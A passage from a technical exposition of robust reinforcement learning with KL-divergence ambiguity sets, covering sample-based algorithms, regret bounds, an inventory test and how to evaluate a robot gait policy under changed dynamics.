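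2. Move $Q(s,a)$ a small step towards $r(s,a) + \gamma m - \gamma\sqrt{2\delta}\,\sigma$.
3. Sample one next state and compute its value from the previous $Q$.
4. Move $m$ a larger step towards that value, and $g$ a larger step towards its square.

The running estimates $m$ and $g$ depend on the current $Q$, so they would always lag behind if $Q$ moved as fast as they did. The step sizes for $Q$ therefore shrink like $1/n$, while those for $m$ and $g$ shrink more slowly, like $1/n^\tau$ with $\tau$ between 1/2 and 1. As a result, $Q$ hardly moves while $m$ and $g$ catch up, and the update to $Q$ never uses a raw sample directly.

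The method converges to the solution of the approximate equation, which differs from the exact robust value. They bound the difference by $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ times the gap between the highest and lowest values. For always walking fast, the approximate value is 4.38 at radius 0.01, compared with the exact 4.34. At radius 0.1 it is 3.22, compared with 3.02. The approximation changes the choice of gait only between a radius of about 0.021, where the exact robust value starts to favour slow walking, and about 0.025, where the approximate value does.

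Wang and Zhang tested the method on stock control. A shop can hold up to 10 units and owe customers up to 5. Each day it orders up to 5 units at a cost of 2 each and sells them for 3 each. Daily demand is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Wang and Zhang first compared the approximate and exact solutions at radii from 0.01 to 0.5. The difference grew roughly in proportion to the radius, and faster at $\gamma = 0.9$ than at $\gamma = 0.7$.

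They then ran the learning algorithm at radius 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.7$. On a log-log plot, the error fell with a fitted slope of $-0.49$, close to the theoretical $-0.5$. At this rate, cutting the error tenfold takes about 110 times as many updates. Each update samples all 96 state-action pairs once, so 20,000 updates use almost two million samples. In 1,000 repeated runs of that length, the theoretical 95 per cent region for two of the learned values contained the result 92.8 per cent of the time.

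Both tests used larger radii than the convergence proof covers. In the learning test, $\gamma(1+\sqrt{2\delta})$ was 1.013, just above the proof's limit of 1. In the first test, every radius exceeded the limit at $\gamma = 0.9$. The good results suggest that the limit is stricter than necessary, but one small inventory problem isn't enough to determine how far it can be relaxed.

### Linked actions, online learning and average reward

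Learning with s-rectangular sets is harder because the best policy may randomise, and there are far more randomised policies than deterministic ones. In the bounds of Yang and colleagues, linking the actions in a KL set multiplies the number of samples needed by the number of actions. Li and colleagues removed this extra factor, so the number of samples grows in proportion to $SA$, as it does for separate balls, though the factor $1/p_{\min}$ remains.

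Online learning is harder for a different reason. The program samples transitions from the nominal kernel, which may rarely lead to the states that matter under the worst kernel. For example, if a next state has a nominal probability of one in 10,000, the worst kernel in a ball of radius 0.1 can make it 225 times as likely. The robust value may then depend heavily on a state that the program has rarely reached.

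The usual measure online is regret. For $K$ episodes, it adds up how far each policy's robust value falls short of the best:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V^*(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1)\big].$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$, and both values are robust. The sum does not count the rewards collected during learning. Dong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP*, justify this with the example of a provider that sees only its own system but wants to serve clients who keep their system details private. They claim the first regret bound for online robust MDPs. For separate $L_1$ balls and episodes of $H$ steps, the bound is of order $SH^2\sqrt{AK}$, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$. They assume that every next state has positive nominal probability.

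Restricting KL balls to the nominal support helps with online learning. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, explain that online learning can take exponentially many samples if the adversary may use next states that never occur in training. KL and chi-square balls rule this out automatically, while total variation balls need an extra assumption. In the drain example, a KL ball leaves out the drain, and a learner couldn't learn about it by walking around a floor without one.

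Ghosh and colleagues also replace the table of values with a general function, such as a neural network, and fit the dual variable along with the value function. Their regret bound depends on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension rather than the number of states or actions. This dimension measures how many substantially different errors the fitted values can make before the data rule them out.

Designers of robots that work indefinitely may care about the average reward per step instead of a discounted total. Lu and colleagues learn to maximize this average by solving a discounted problem with $\gamma$ close to 1. If $h$ is the largest difference that the starting state makes to the long-run total reward, they need on the order of $SAh^2/(p_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$ samples to estimate the best average and $SAh^2/(p_{\min}^2\varepsilon^2)$ to find a good policy. Their bounds require only that some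 policy can get from any state to any other, apart from states that the robot eventually leaves for good, whereas earlier bounds for KL required every policy to keep moving through the whole environment.

### Testing a robust policy under changed dynamics

A program can learn the robust value accurately and still do badly at deployment if the ball was wrong. Most experiments in these papers don't test for this. The inventory test above measures convergence to the approximate robust value, using only samples from the nominal demand. Lu and colleagues check that their error falls like $1/\sqrt n$, and Yang and colleagues check how often their confidence intervals contain the robust value.

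One way to test robustness is to train the shop's policy on the nominal demand and then evaluate it on a different demand. Suppose the probability of a demand of 4 rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the probability of a demand of 3 falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The divergence is 0.058, so the new distribution is inside the ball of radius 0.1 and the guarantee applies. If customers sometimes want 5 units, the new distribution is outside the ball at any radius. If a report describes the test only as "changed demand", readers can't tell whether the guarantee applies.

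Awad and colleagues test their policies in a changed environment and report that their transfer method consistently beats robust and non-robust baselines on standard control tasks. But their ambiguity sets are total variation balls, and their method uses samples from the environment in which they test it. The result therefore supports moving the centre of the set towards deployment data, but it isn't evidence for using a KL ball.

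The robot shows what such a test can reveal and what it can hide. The ordinary policy walks fast, and the KL-robust policy for radius 0.1 walks slowly. Their exact values on five floors are:

| Floor | Fast slips | Slow slips | Inside the ball? | Ordinary policy | KL-robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.05 | 0 | Yes | 6.90 | 4.00 |
| Training | 0.1 | 0 | Yes | 5.26 | 4.00 |
| Worn | 0.2 | 0 | Yes | 3.57 | 4.00 |
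| Badly worn | 0.4 | 0 | No | 2.17 | 4.00 |
| Polished | 0.2 | 0.05 | No | 3.57 | 2.76 |

The second row shows that when nothing has changed, the robust policy's value is 24 per cent lower than the ordinary policy's. A test that leaves out this row can make any cautious policy look good. On the new floor, which is also inside the ball, the robust policy's value is 42 per cent lower.

The robust policy has its largest advantage on the badly worn floor, which is outside the ball, so the guarantee doesn't apply there. It does well because the slow gait still never slips. On the polished floor, the slow gait slips occasionally, and the robust policy earns less than the ordinary one and less than its supposed minimum of 4. An experimenter who varied only the fast gait's slip probability would conclude that the KL-robust policy withstands shifts well beyond the ball's radius.

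The comparison should also include other simple ways of making a policy cautious, because beating a policy trained with the default settings does not show that the KL ball was needed. For example, an ordinary planner trained with a discount factor of 0.95 would also walk slowly, because it would then lose more future reward by falling. It would match the KL-robust policy on every floor in the table.

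Small tests can also mislead by chance. On the worn floor, the return from walking fast has a standard deviation of about 2.2, while the two policies differ by only 0.43 on average. It takes about 100 test episodes for this difference to reach two standard errors. Training results also vary. With 20 samples per pair, the plug-in method learns to walk fast in 12 per cent of runs. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the training too, because 100 episodes with one trained policy provide little evidence about the method that produced it.
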